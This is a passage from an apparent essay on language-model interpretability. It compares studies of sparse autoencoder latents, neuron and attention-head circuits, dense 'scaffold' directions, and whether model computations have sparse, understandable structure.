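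The same direction also inflates the usual reconstruction score. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top latents that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. This is a one-dimensional version of the scaffold, and it suggests that setting aside a small dense part makes the sparse remainder more reliable. But Gemma 2 2B is one of the least affected models, so the dominant direction probably explains only part of what Deng and colleagues found.

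A few dense latents can make the edges of a whole graph look dense, because a latent active on half of all tokens can feed other latents on half of all tokens. Moving such latents into a separate path with 24 dimensions would shorten the list of inputs for everything downstream, but would add one input that nobody can interpret latent by latent.

### Whether a circuit holds for a whole task

A small circuit for one input says little about a task if the next input uses a different one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, logical expressions and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with an attribution method and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the units that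 appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

They measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy on a task fell when they zeroed its own circuit with how much it fell when they zeroed the circuits of the other five tasks. The table gives the results for the attribution method they used most, a version of integrated gradients.

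| Units | Median reuse across examples | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers recur from example to example, but zeroing the circuit for addition harms other tasks about as much as zeroing those tasks' own circuits. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task but mostly change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani repeated the test with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and got nearly the same result as for neurons. Average reuse was 17.3 percent for latents and 9.4 percent for neurons. Most of that difference came from addition, and larger dictionaries did not increase reuse.

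Li and Subramani tested what the recurring units may be doing in a task where the model must name the person who receives a gift. Zeroing the 256 latents shared by at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100 percent. Zeroing each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making that name more than 100,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared latents represent the template's wording, while the latents that choose the name differ from one example to the next.

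The latent circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits (226 units against 2,242), and zeroing them did about as much damage. Most of the size gap comes from unequal starting budgets. The neuron budget was the top 10 percent of all neurons in the model, about 24,000, while the latent budget was the top 10 percent of only those latents that differ between an example and its altered copy, about 1,100 to 3,100. The similar damage is still some evidence for dictionaries over neurons, contrary to Arora and colleagues.

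The particular units found in a circuit depend heavily on the attribution method. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 for heads and layers and 0.16 for neurons, where 1 means identical. With a single method, the head-and-layer circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The broad contrast between coarse and fine units is much more secure, since it held under both methods and also when Li and Subramani replaced units with their averages instead of zeros.

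### How all of these results can hold

| Study | Units | What the reduced model must do | Value given to removed parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kervadec and colleagues, first study | Vectors passed between tokens and layers, ranked by size | Match all next-token probabilities | Zero | Error falls in a straight line as edges return |
| Kervadec and colleagues, second study | The same vectors, ranked by share of a node's input | Match all next-token probabilities | Zero | 1% of edges recovers 40–60% of the probability mass |
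| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons | Prefer the right one of two verb forms | Average | About 200 neurons are enough |
| Li and Subramani | Heads and layers, neurons, or SAE latents | Lose accuracy on six tasks when the circuit goes | Zero, with averages as a check | Coarse units recur, fine units are specific |
| Deng and colleagues | A 24-dimensional part of one layer's activations | Lose next-token accuracy when the part goes | Removed | Loss rises 7.5-fold |

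The tests by Arora and colleagues and by Kervadec and colleagues differ most in what they count as necessary. Arora and colleagues set a neuron to its average, which keeps whatever all the test sentences have in common, such as being in English or having a verb come next. A neuron then counts only if it affects the difference between singular and plural. Kervadec and colleagues set an edge to zero, which removes the common part too, and their test requires matching every probability, which takes all the machinery for writing plausible text. A model may therefore need 200 neurons for the first test and thousands of edges for the second without any contradiction.

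If the scaffold holds broad information such as the topic, it barely changes between "The parents" and "The parent", so replacing it with its average preserves nearly all of it. A grammar circuit can therefore look complete while relying on a dense component that the test leaves almost intact.

Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuit is also compatible with the 3.9 percent reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, of which 9.4 percent, or roughly 2,200, recur. A shared circuit of 200 neurons could fit within that recurring set, though the models and tasks differ. The other neurons in each example's top 10 percent vary, and some probably score highly because of noise. None of the five studies used an adversary to restore removed parts in the worst combination, so the effects of removals may cancel out in any of the small circuits.

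### Whether understanding needs sparse connections

Farnik claimed that people cannot understand a part that depends on thousands of others unless its function has a simpler form. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori adds that a latent in an ordinary dictionary typically responds slightly to a long tail of earlier latents. On this view, the neuron circuit's 100,000 edges make it a failure, even though it has few nodes.

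Kervadec and colleagues take the opposite position, and they kept it after their estimate of density fell. They write that interpretability research need not be limited to very sparse circuits, and that tools from graph theory could describe dense computation. They suggest measuring centrality, which ranks nodes by how much of the graph depends on them, and modularity, which measures whether the graph divides into groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. They also warn that a sparse circuit may be one of several redundant routes to the same answer, in which case finding it would not explain how the model normally gets there.

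I think this argument is weaker than it looks. A modular graph has sparse connections between groups of nodes, so a researcher who relies on modularity still needs sparsity, but between groups instead of individual nodes. Centrality can identify an important node but not what it computes. Neither tool has yet produced an explanation of a model's behaviour that anyone has tested by intervention.

The scaffold is a better example of dense structure that people might understand. A map between two spaces of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, takes about 5.3 million numbers to specify, but only about 110,000 if it passes through 24 dimensions. Using few dimensions can therefore make a computation simpler even if every output depends on every input. Researchers can also learn something about such a part without reading its edges. Deng and colleagues, for example, found that topic information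 depends on the scaffold. This knowledge is less detailed than a circuit, and it would not show how the model uses the topic.

A third possibility is that some behaviour has no short description in any terms. The second study by Kervadec and colleagues found some evidence for this. Once the reduced model recovers the top tenth of the probability mass, each further step multiplies the number of edges by about the same factor. They take this to mean that many fairly independent routes each add a little to the prediction. Uncertain predictions and rare words need more edges, as one would expect if the model stores a lot of detailed knowledge.

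However, a long description can still be easy to understand in parts. A telephone directory is very long and cannot be shortened much, but each number depends on a single name. A language model might have millions of latents that each depend on a few others. These sparse connections would make any part of the model understandable, although nobody could read the whole. The bad case for interpretability is a single output that depends on thousands of inputs in a way that no change of units simplifies. The experiments so far cannot establish that such outputs are common, because a search for sparse connections may fail only because it used the wrong units or, as with the first density estimate, the wrong ranking.
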